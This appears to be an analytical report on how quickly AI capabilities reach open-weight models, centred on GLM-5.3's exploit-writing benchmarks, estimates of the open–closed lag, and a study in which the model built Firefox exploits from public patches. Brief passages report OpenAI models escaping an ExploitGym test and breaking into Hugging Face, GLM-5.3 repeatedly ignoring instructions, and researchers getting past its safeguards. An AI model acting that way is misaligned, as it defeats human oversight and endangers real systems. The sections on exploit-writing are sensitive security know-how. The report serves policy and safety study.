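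Articles written in mid-August imply that the weights would arrive around 28 August, but they seem to have come three days earlier. *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian technology company noze, gives the release date as 25 August. noze checked Z.ai's Hugging Face account on 18 August, when the weights weren't there, and again on 2 September. Its date is the best supported, though noze may have read it from the site afterwards, and a developer can create a Hugging Face page before opening it to the public. The delay was therefore 11 days, or 14 at most.

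Z.ai also promised to limit the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users. It can do this on its own service, but acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with the weights. The licence's only unusual condition doesn't apply to individuals or small companies. It requires companies that sell access to AI models and have revenue above $10 billion a year to pass a security review by Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 commercially.

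The delay's effect is unclear. A month after the release, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2. That model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but never refused in ten exploit-writing tasks that didn't mention a malicious purpose. Anyone who runs the weights privately can remove the refusals, so two more weeks of work on the refusals could only have slowed people who didn't know how to remove them or didn't bother.

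### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Z.ai published scores on three tests, each of which measures a different part of an attack.

- CyberGym has 1,507 tasks. The model reads the source code of a program with a known flaw and must show that it has found the flaw by making the program fail.
- ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, and builds the strongest exploit it can.
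- ExploitGym has 869 tasks in which the model must develop a working attack within a time limit.

Researchers developed the two exploit tests shortly after Mythos Preview appeared. Anthropic says no public test of exploit writing had been hard enough to measure the model, and it worked with the researchers to run the model on both new tests.

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym, 2 hours / 6 hours |
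|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 77.2% | 24.4% | 29 / 39 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 80.0% | 32.2% | 36 / 70 |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 84.5% | 54.4% | 105 / 130 |
| Mythos 5 (closed) | 83.8% | 78.0% | 181 / 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 83.6% | 76.5% | 216 / 293 |

Z.ai's page attributes the scores in the Mythos 5 row to Fable 5, while Baptista and Chen attribute the exploit scores to Mythos 5. The two products share an underlying model.

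GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym means little. The 0.7-point difference is about 11 of 1,507 tasks, and with one attempt per task, chance could easily produce it. All five models also score within eight points of each other, although the exploit tests show very large differences between them. Epoch AI describes the same problem in earlier comparisons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Scores on many of the tests then in use were already near the maximum, so they could hardly show that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

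CyberGym shows that an open-weight model can now find known types of flaw about as reliably as the best closed models. This helps defenders, who mostly need to find and fix flaws. Attackers need to exploit them, and GLM-5.3 was still well behind at that. Given six hours, it solved 15% of the ExploitGym tasks, while Mythos 5 solved 28%.

#### What an ExploitBench score means

ExploitBench gives credit for partial success. A model can earn up to 16 flags on each flaw, for steps that range from crashing the program at the right place, through reading and changing memory, to running any code the attacker likes. A model that earned five of the 16 flags on every flaw would score 31% without completing an attack. Kimi K3 could therefore score 32.2% in Z.ai's test even though the British and American testers never saw it reach the last step.

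In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports that the model built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), compared with 56 (14%) for Mythos Preview. This difference is too small to establish which model is better. Their ExploitBench scores are also close, at 54.4% for GLM-5.3 in Z.ai's test and 57.2% for Mythos Preview in CAISI's.

The two organisations ran the test differently, however. Z.ai gave a model credit for everything it achieved across three attempts at each flaw, and its figures are slightly higher than CAISI's for GLM-5.2 (24.4% versus 21.4%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (40.0% versus 38.1%), so GLM-5.3 might have scored a few points lower under CAISI's method. At writing exploits, GLM-5.3 appears nearly equal to April's Mythos Preview but clearly weaker than Mythos 5.

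Z.ai adjusted the time limits on ExploitGym by the typical speed of each model, which it gives as 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. According to noze, this gives the models equal numbers of tokens. But the footnote on Z.ai's page can also mean that each model gets two hours at its own typical speed, in which case GLM-5.3 could write nearly three times as much as Kimi K3. The scores fit this second reading better. Kimi K3 nearly doubled its score when it had six hours instead of two, as a model short of tokens would, while GLM-5.3 gained only 24%. Part of GLM-5.3's lead over Kimi K3 may therefore come from its speed. Z.ai also doesn't list the two closed models among those it ran on this test, so their scores probably come from someone else's runs.

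Other testers confirm that GLM-5.3 was a large step for open-weight models. Fasano and colleagues cite a CAISI assessment of 17 September that ranks it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop exploits was more than double that of GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

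### Four months, or seven?

Three organisations have estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber skills. All their figures are lags in matched capability.

| Tester | Open-weight model | Closed models at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | models from January to September 2025 | various | 6–10 months |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
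| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| CAISI, four cyber tests combined | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | the best of 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 months |

#### Short tasks and long attacks

AISI used 70 short tasks, such as breaking a cipher or working out how a program works from its executable file. It sorted them into four levels of difficulty, from 18 tasks that a data analyst might manage to eight for people with at least ten years in cybersecurity. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 at every level, so its result doesn't come only from the easy tasks.

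The simulated network has about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to complete all 32 steps of the attack. Each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6's progress up to step 11, then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models even when it came out.

AISI can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or because it loses track of a long plan. Either would help explain why open models lag more here. The network has no defenders who might notice the attack, so even a model that completed the attack might fail against a well-protected company.

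CAISI used a statistical method called item response theory to combine the results of several tests. The method estimates the difficulty d of each task and the ability a of each model together, from the record of which models solved which tasks. On CAISI's scale, the probability that a model solves a task is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − a)/400))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving it. With 400 points more ability, its odds are ten times as good, which is a 91% chance. This method lets CAISI compare models that haven't all taken the same tests, but a single number hides uneven skills. For example, GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on CAISI's set of hacking puzzles (70.5% to 65.6%) but much worse on ExploitBench (40.7% to 57.2%).

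#### Why the later estimate is longer

In July AISI reported that the lag had narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October Epoch AI study by Barry, put GLM-5.3's lag at 6 to 7 months. GLM-5.3 was much better than GLM-5.2 on every exploit test, so the October estimate doesn't necessarily mean that open models had started to fall behind again.

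The April models probably account for part of this. When Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared, AISI observed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing. GLM-5.2 had matched closed models from before those jumps, and AISI warned that its figures didn't predict whether open models would make similar ones. If Epoch counts from the release of GLM-5.3's weights, six to seven months earlier is late January to late February, before the jumps. Testers would then have matched both GLM models to roughly the same generation of closed models, although GLM-5.3 came out ten weeks after GLM-5.2 and was much stronger.

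This can happen when the best closed models improve suddenly. If an open model lands between the February and April levels, an analyst could match it to either month, and the choice would change the estimated lag by about two months.

The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. GLM-5.3 seems to have no lag on CyberGym, and a lag of less than five months on exploit writing if one accepts it as nearly equal to Mythos Preview. An index that includes other skills can give a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for general ability since January, which is shorter than Epoch's cyber figure.

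#### Models that people can actually use

All these estimates compare open models with closed models at full strength. CAISI, for instance, switched off the outer layer of safeguards on Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 when it measured their abilities. Ordinary customers can't turn these safeguards off, and they can't use Mythos Preview at all.

Someone without special access, then, must choose between a slightly older model with hardly any restrictions and a newer one that may refuse to help. Hugging Face faced this choice when OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a test in the summer. Axios reports that safeguards kept the leading American models from helping with the investigation, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2. A criminal stopped by the same safeguards could do the same. For people these safeguards block, the lag in practice may be shorter than any figure in the table, or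 even negative.

### From published fixes to attacks on Firefox

Firefox is open source, so Mozilla's programmers publish changes to its code before users receive the update. The time between the two is called the patch gap. During this gap, anyone who understands a published fix can attack even users running the latest release. Until recently, this took scarce expertise and a lot of work.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this for six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, the model had up to 48 hours and only the information that was public on the release date. It succeeded on all six, each time producing a web page that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited it, without a click or a download. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

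The computing cost about $1,000 per version, which, like the $50 for s1, covers only the final run. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic copy of the browser's environment, cut off from the internet. A criminal would not need to repeat all of this work, but would probably need some of it, as well as a way to bring victims to the page.

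The six successes are also less independent than they look. The attacks on the most recent versions all combined a flaw from the patch gap with a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, and they expect this to make similar attacks harder. However, GLM-5.3 found a way around protections that it couldn't have defeated using the published patch alone, which is more impressive than reading a patch.

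The model failed against Chrome, despite about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. Moonshot planned to release the weights of a possibly stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November.

Epoch's six out of six isn't directly comparable to Mythos Preview's eight exploits from 18 Firefox patches, because the tests had different goals. Anthropic counted individual patches and wanted exploits that could run code. Epoch counted whole releases, so its model could choose the most promising of several fixes and only had to read a file. Still, the results show that an open-weight model can now do a version of what Anthropic had restricted to its partners in April.

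No provider blocked the experiment. Ament and colleagues had described it to GLM-5.3 as a security exercise, but say their actions otherwise looked just like a real attacker's.

### Who can run 753 billion weights

GLM-5.3 is far too big for an ordinary home computer. Its 753 billion weights take up 753 gigabytes at 8 bits each and about 377 gigabytes at 4 bits. Sixteen gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each would barely hold the 4-bit weights. The model uses only 40 billion weights for each token, which makes it faster than its size suggests, but the others still have to be in memory or in storage that the computer can read quickly. CAISI ran GLM-5.2, which has the same base model, on rented data-centre chips.

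Volunteers compressed GLM-5.3 anyway. By 2 September, noze had counted 74,544 downloads of compressed copies by Unsloth, a company that makes tools for running and training models. Other people had published versions in at least four more formats, including one for Apple computers. noze considers these copies practical for a laboratory to run. *GLM 5.3 GGUF*, a page by Hugging Face user Coder40-95, explains how to connect a 4-bit copy to OpenClaw, a program that lets a model carry out tasks on the user's computer. CAISI tested an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2, so its results don't show how much of the model's skill at writing exploits remains at 4 bits.

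Z.ai's page for GLM-5.3 later listed 37 compressed versions but only three fine-tuned ones. Compressing a model this large is much easier than retraining it. The most popular models among makers of uncensored chatbots are at most about a hundredth of its size. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, with 321 billion weights. People had downloaded it 441,348 times by 2 September, nearly five times as often as the large model. Even compressed to 4 bits per weight, it needs about 160 gigabytes. The exploit scores above are for the large model, not Flash.

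Model size matters less than it did for LLaMA, because hardly anyone needs to own the hardware. Z.ai's service charges $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, and the Firefox experiments also used commercial services. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

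However, only people who rent or own whole machines and run the weights themselves escape a provider's supervision. Far fewer people can do this with GLM-5.3 than could run LLaMA on a laptop in 2023, though governments and well-funded criminals easily can.

### Brockman's warning and Z.ai's "open shield"

Three days after GLM-5.3 was announced, OpenAI president Greg Brockman warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anthropic made a similar argument in September, when Fasano and colleagues wrote that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious people could do. They added that defenders could benefit from the model too.

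Both companies sell closed models, so they have a commercial reason to object to free ones. OpenAI's position was also awkward because its own models had escaped from an ExploitGym test and broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier.

Z.ai defended the release as a benefit to defenders. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote, and must also have "an open shield". It said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in Linux. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. The count is Z.ai's own, and it is lower than the 10,000 vulnerabilities that the Glasswing partners found. But restricted programmes can't include everyone who maintains software, and a volunteer maintainer whom Anthropic hasn't invited can still use GLM-5.3.

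The strongest objection to relying on open models for defense is that defenders may adapt more slowly than attackers. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, calls this overstated, saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The Firefox study partly supports him, because the attacker needed less than two days and the victims were already using the newest version. It also partly supports Delangue, because the researchers' work with an open model led Mozilla to fix a flaw it might not otherwise have known about.

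### Is there any recorded misuse?

More than a month after GLM-5.3 was released, no one had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Blanco's source is Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and looked at the question on 6 October. Lambert thinks the lack of attributed attacks weakens the case for banning open models. In August he described GLM-5.3 as another step towards the "inevitable proliferation" of strong cyber capabilities, so he doesn't doubt that the model is capable.

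Six weeks is a short time for this kind of evidence to appear. Companies often discover a break-in months after it happened, and an exploit doesn't usually show which model wrote it, if any did. The lack of reports is therefore evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but only weak evidence against quiet use by spies or careful criminals.

There is one report of criminal or state use of open tools from the same period. According to Axios, researchers at the security company Dream found in the week of Z.ai's announcement that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Axios doesn't name the model the agents used. If they ran on downloaded weights, it can't have been GLM-5.3, because Z.ai hadn't yet released that model's weights.

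The evidence of hobbyists using GLM-5.3 so far consists of downloads, compressed copies and instructions for running them. Nobody has documented an amateur using the model to break into a real system.

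## What the aggregate measurements show

Each of the six cases gives the lag for a single technique. To estimate how far open models trail closed ones in general, analysts compare the scores of many models of both kinds on the same tests. Most estimates since October 2025 fall between three and ten months. The estimates differ partly because analysts use different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

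### Turning scores into months

The simplest measure of a matched-capability lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first model to reach certain scores on several tests. DeepSeek's R1 reached some of them on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months later.

*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, does this for 17 tests, usually at every fifth percentage point, and gets about 110 lags. The team that wrote it also runs WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning programming tasks. They left out a lag if some untested model would probably have reached the score first. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements, and the team overruled some.

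Even for o1-preview and R1, the measured lag depends on the test. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) combines several reasoning tests into one score, on which R1 was 12.1 points behind o1-preview. By that measure, open models did not catch up until DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview's release. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that on WeirdML, open models had still not caught up with o1 after 11 months.

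The threshold method also tends to give longer lags than a direct comparison of two models, because a strong open model can pass several old scores at once. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, passed one score that closed models had reached about ten months earlier. The WeirdML team counts this as a ten-month lag, although Kimi K2.5 itself was less than ten months behind.

### The main estimates

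Epoch AI combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index, using the same kind of statistical model as CAISI. In October 2025, it estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch's headline rounds the average to three months. The lag varied widely over that period. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

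In May 2026, Epoch AI measured the lag differently. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. This rule counts a near-tie as a tie, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch required the open model to have the higher score.

CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. The estimate of 3.4 months by yaroslavvb came from matching GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4 instead. Cloutier and colleagues agree with CAISI. GLM-5.2 was the first open model to pass GPT-5.2 on their tests of programming, web research and office work.

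Moonshot's Kimi K3 is an even clearer example of how much the choice of index matters. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 57 points in July, the third-highest score of any model. scaling01 (2026) calculates in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that this put it less than two months behind the US frontier. On a preliminary version of Epoch's index, however, Kimi K3 scored between two closed models from February and March. scaling01 notes that agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general ability.

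| Estimate | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier range for open models of any size | cited August 2025 | 5–22 |
| Epoch AI, own index | October 2025 | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI, own index | May 2026 | 4, or 6 if near-ties don't count |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 2026 | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 2026 | 8–10 |
| yaroslavvb, GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 |
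| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 6 |
| scaling01, Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 |
| scaling01, Kimi K3, Epoch's index | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, two closed models from late 2025 | August 2026 | 4.8 and 6 |

The figures for single models measure the gap on the day a new open model appears, when it is smallest. The gap then grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives. If that takes two months, the average gap is a month longer than the gap on release day. scaling01 also dates Kimi K3 from its announcement, before anyone could download the weights.

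Epoch AI's four-month lag is the most recent average for general ability, and the August figures from Cloutier and colleagues are the most recent of any kind. By late November Epoch AI had added only narrower results, including a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly. Artificial Analysis' comparison page for open-weight models, *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, now puts two newer models, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4, at the top, but it doesn't convert their scores into months of lag.

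### What one gaming card can run

For hobbyists, a lag measured with Kimi K3 is of limited use. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits each, and 44 of the largest gaming cards would barely hold them. Epoch's estimate of August 2025 covers models that fit on a single card, and its range of 6 to 12 months comes from four different measures:

| Measure | Average lag in months |
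|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 7.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 7.4 |
| LM Arena (people vote for the better of two answers) | 12.4 |

Epoch AI first worked out how large a model each card could hold. The card's memory has to hold the weights, a cache that stores the conversation so far, and some working space:

memory = weights + cache + overhead

Each weight is stored in slightly more than 4 bits, or 0.54 bytes. Epoch allowed 6.6 gibibytes (GiB, slightly larger than gigabytes) of memory for a conversation of about 8,000 tokens and 2 GiB for overhead. An RTX 4090 has 22.4 GiB, which leaves room for about 27 billion weights. An RTX 5090 has 29.8 GiB and can hold about 40 billion.

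Those limits are too high for reasoning models, which often write 20,000 tokens for one answer. Epoch estimates that the cache takes up 15 GiB at that length, which by the same arithmetic leaves room for only about 25 billion weights on the RTX 5090 and about 11 billion on the RTX 4090. But developers can shrink the cache, and users can move part of a model to the computer's main memory if they accept slower answers.

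Epoch hasn't updated this estimate, so there is no reliable lag for home hardware in late 2026. The hardware itself has changed little. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) recommends the RTX 5090, from early 2025, as a $2,000 alternative to data-centre cards that cost over $25,000. A list by the website Intelligibberish (2026) shows what such cards could run in May:

- Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B writes about 30 to 40 tokens per second on an RTX 4090. The list gives it 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software.
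- Google's Gemma 4 31B runs at about 30 tokens per second.
- A Qwen model with 35 billion weights, of which it uses about 3 billion per token, reaches 100 to 120 tokens per second but scores a little lower on software repair.
- DeepSeek V4-Flash needs at least 33 gigabytes, one more than an RTX 5090 has.

These models are good enough for some real work. One commenter on the LessWrong analysis had access to Claude Opus 4.6 but sometimes chose Qwen 3.6 27B instead. It automated the boring parts of programming, and its limits forced the commenter to keep up with the code.

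Open models small enough to run on one graphics card are well short of the frontier. On 2 December 2026 Artificial Analysis reported a score of 11 for one new model of this kind, MiniCPM5-15B. In November it had reported 36 for Claude Haiku 5.5, a closed model that Anthropic sells as a small, cheap option. MiniCPM5-15B is built for speed, with only 2.5 billion weights active at a time, and a slower model that fills the card would probably do better.

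Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecasts that a single RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months, around the end of 2027. That is about two years after the release of GPT-5.2, the closed model that CAISI considers equal to GLM-5.2. Osman promotes local AI and has no obvious reason to be pessimistic. If he is right, broad ability takes about twice as long to reach home hardware as the top of Epoch's range. Tuning small models to particular tests could explain much of the difference.

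Most people can avoid the memory limit by renting. Using prices from April 2024 to October 2025, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition, they attribute a threefold annual improvement to better methods, which also benefit people who keep the same hardware at home.

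### Tuned models, missing scores and delayed releases

Anyone can download the questions in a public test, so developers can train on them, by accident or on purpose, or build practice tasks that closely resemble them. The LessWrong analysis provides the best evidence that this makes open models look better than they are. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. The two sets show similar trends over time, so public tests are still informative.

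The private figure probably overstates somewhat how far open models lag behind closed ones. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through other companies' services, which sometimes run the models badly. Closed developers may also have seen some of the questions. OpenAI funded one of the tests, FrontierMath, and has access to most of its problems. Testers also usually try more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky early high score. The true lag on this kind of task therefore probably lies between the two figures.

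Real work is harder to measure. The WeirdML team suspects that open models are even further behind on such work, because large closed companies learn from more business customers, but calls this speculation. As a small piece of evidence, Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 may outscore it on their own tests, partly because Anthropic has built better software around Fable.

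Missing scores can also distort the measured lag. In October 2025, Epoch AI had too few scores to rate two strong open models, gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, and warned that this made the gap look larger than it was. DeepSeek V4-Pro had no index score in Epoch's May 2026 data, a month after its release. The LessWrong analysis had a similar problem with Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The analysis's main data source for the test had almost no Chinese open models, so the team added five by hand, partly from developers' own reports.

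Closed companies' unreleased models distort the figures the other way. Epoch has no score for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to partners in April. scaling01 estimates it at 161 points on Epoch's index, compared with 155.5 for Kimi K3. Leaving Mythos Preview out makes the frontier look closer than it is, though including it wouldn't change Kimi K3's lag, because Kimi K3 matches closed models from before April.

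Release dates also don't account for the period when only the developer has a model. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview starting on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. The time between a laboratory first having a capability and anyone being able to download it can therefore be months longer than the published lags.

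### The same lag can mean a bigger difference

The capability gap between the best open and closed models depends on both the lag in months and how fast the frontier moves. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier gained about 8 index points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. A four-month lag equals a gap of about 2.7 points at the earlier pace and 5 at the later one, so people who use only open models are now nearly twice as far behind for the same lag.

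The measured difference in the first five months of 2026 was larger still, at 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI compares this to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. A developer with open models at GPT-5's level would have needed that long to catch up at OpenAI's pace. At 15 points a year, 8 points is 6.4 months of progress. This is much closer to Epoch's stricter estimate of six months than to its headline estimate of four, which is shorter partly because it counts near-ties.

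Epoch found a difference of 7 points in October 2025, but the interval of 0 to 14 is too wide to show whether the difference in ability has grown.

Much of the faster pace comes from reasoning models. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since o1-preview, while models without reasoning gained 6. Without R1 and the open reasoning models that followed it, open developers would have fallen behind by a further 8 points a year.

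To forecast when open models will catch up with the frontier, scaling01 extended the trends on Epoch's index. scaling01 expected Chinese models to reach Mythos Preview's estimated score in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement, with a range of about 9 to 14 months. Kimi K3's lag on that index was about five months. The forecast lag is longer because Mythos Preview was well above the trend. The forecast applies to general ability, and open models can catch up sooner on a single skill, as GLM-5.3 nearly did in writing exploits.

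### Closing, steady or widening?

Published analyses disagree about whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. Cloutier and colleagues find that it is. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and find that in each new era, open models took half as long as in the previous one to match the era's first closed model. The LessWrong analysis finds that the gap has been growing since R1. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that it has widened slightly since October 2025. Interconnects wrote in early 2026 that a gap of about six months was "holding steady".

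The evidence that open models are rapidly closing the gap with closed ones is weaker than it looks. It comes from three eras, each measured with different tests, and the result for the latest era depends on which closed model the lag is measured from. Cloutier and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.5, which open models matched in 4.8 months. GPT-5.2, the other candidate, did better on their tests, and open models took six months to match it. That is less than a third shorter than the 8.5-month lag in the reasoning era.

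The evidence that the gap is widening isn't strong either. Epoch's estimate rose from 3.5 to 4 months, but that increase is well within the uncertainty of the first figure, and Epoch changed its method between the two estimates. The LessWrong analysis measures growth from January 2025, when R1 had just narrowed the gap to its smallest. On yaroslavvb's index, the gap was at its widest, 9.8 months, only a few weeks before R1, so choosing a different starting month can reverse the trend.

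Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* contains evidence both for and against the view that open models are catching up with closed ones. The company got its date by extending the trend on one index until the gap reached zero. That date has passed, and the strongest public models are still closed. The company also repeated the calculation for 18 measures from Artificial Analysis and found that the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months. Open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two in programming, but the lag had grown moderately on most of the other measures.

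This evidence best fits a steady lag of about four to six months on public tests, and probably a few months more on private ones. The main exception is programming, where open models have clearly caught up a lot. They also seemed to be catching up in cyber skills in July, when Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that AISI had found a narrower gap than in 2025. Epoch's longer estimate in October makes that less certain. For models that fit on a gaming card, the only measured trend is from August 2025, when they were gaining 125 points a year in LM Arena's ratings while the frontier gained 80. They were therefore catching up in people's preferences, the measure on which they were furthest behind.

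## What makes a lag long or short

On public tests, open models have stayed about four to six months behind closed ones. Individual cases vary much more, from six days to 26 months. GPT-2 and GPT-3 have separate rows in the table below, as do Stable Diffusion and DreamBooth, because they spread in different ways. The last two columns show time from the arrival of the open equivalent.

| What spread | How | Who made the open version | Demonstration to open equivalent | To home use | To documented misuse |
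|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | replication | two students, on Google's chips | 6 months | unknown | none found in 11 weeks |
| GPT-3 (2020) | rival models of the same size | Meta, then BigScience | 23 months for researchers, 26 for everyone | about 8 months, through LLaMA | unknown |
| Image generation (2022) | rival model with open weights | Stability AI | 4 months | under 4 months | within months |
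| DreamBooth (2022) | new code from a published method | one programmer | 12 days | under 4 months | unknown |
| LLaMA (2023) | leak | Meta trained it, an unknown person posted it | 6 days | about 3 days | unknown |
| Reasoning (2024) | rival model with open weights | DeepSeek | 130 days | same day | unknown |
| Claude Code (2026) | leaked source, rewritten with AI | one developer | no full equivalent; partial rewrite within hours of the leak | about a week | unknown |
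| Writing exploits (2026) | rival model with open weights | Z.ai | under 5 months | too big for home computers | none attributed in 6 weeks |

The two entries of "under 4 months" are upper limits. Hobbyists could train DreamBooth on a gaming card by mid-December 2022. Running an image model takes less memory than training it, so they could probably run Stable Diffusion at home much earlier. The misuse column has too many gaps to estimate from it how soon misuse usually follows.

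LLaMA's six days are also a misleading measure of how long an ability takes to spread, because they measure how long Meta kept control of one set of weights. LLaMA's ability was roughly that of GPT-3, which was already 33 months old.

### Two steps at different speeds

Techniques seem to spread in two steps. Producing an open equivalent of a closed laboratory's technique takes months or years and usually depends on a well-funded organisation. Once the weights are open, amateurs can make home versions themselves in hours to weeks.

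GPT-3, Stable Diffusion, R1 and GLM-5.3 fit the claim about closed laboratories. Their open equivalents took four to 26 months to appear and came from companies or, with BLOOM, a state-supported project. GPT-2 mostly fits too, because the students who copied it relied on Google's hardware.

LLaMA, DreamBooth and Claude Code are exceptions because the people who spread these techniques had no large training bill to pay. Meta had already trained LLaMA, Stability AI had trained the model that the open version of DreamBooth altered, and Claude Code is ordinary software. So the slow part is finding someone who can afford to train a capable model and is willing to give it away.

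The claim about home versions holds for LLaMA and R1. Epoch AI lists a score of 62% on GPQA Diamond, the science test, for the 32-billion-weight version of R1 from January 2025. OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller closed model released alongside o1-preview, had scored 60 to 62% four months earlier. People with one gaming card matched o1-mini about as soon as anyone did. They waited longer to match the full o1, which scored 75% in December 2024. The best home-sized model on Epoch's list still scored one point lower in July 2025.

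BLOOM is the exception because it was far too big for home computers, so hobbyists had to wait for a different model. GLM-5.3 is a partial exception because volunteers compressed it within about a week, but hardly anyone has retrained it.

### Base models, methods and money

Training costs help explain why GPT-3 took longer to replicate than GPT-2, but they can't explain why R1 followed o1-preview so quickly. DeepSeek's base model took ten times as much computing as GPT-3, yet R1's lag was about a sixth as long as GPT-3's. DeepSeek had already trained the base model, so adding reasoning cost only $294,000.

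Sorting the cases by what the imitators already had gives a clearer pattern:

| | Method public | Method secret |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator had a suitable base model | DreamBooth: 12 days; TinyZero: 4 days after R1 | R1: 130 days; GLM-5.3: under 5 months |
| Imitator had to train one | GPT-2: 6 months; GPT-3: 26 months | no case |

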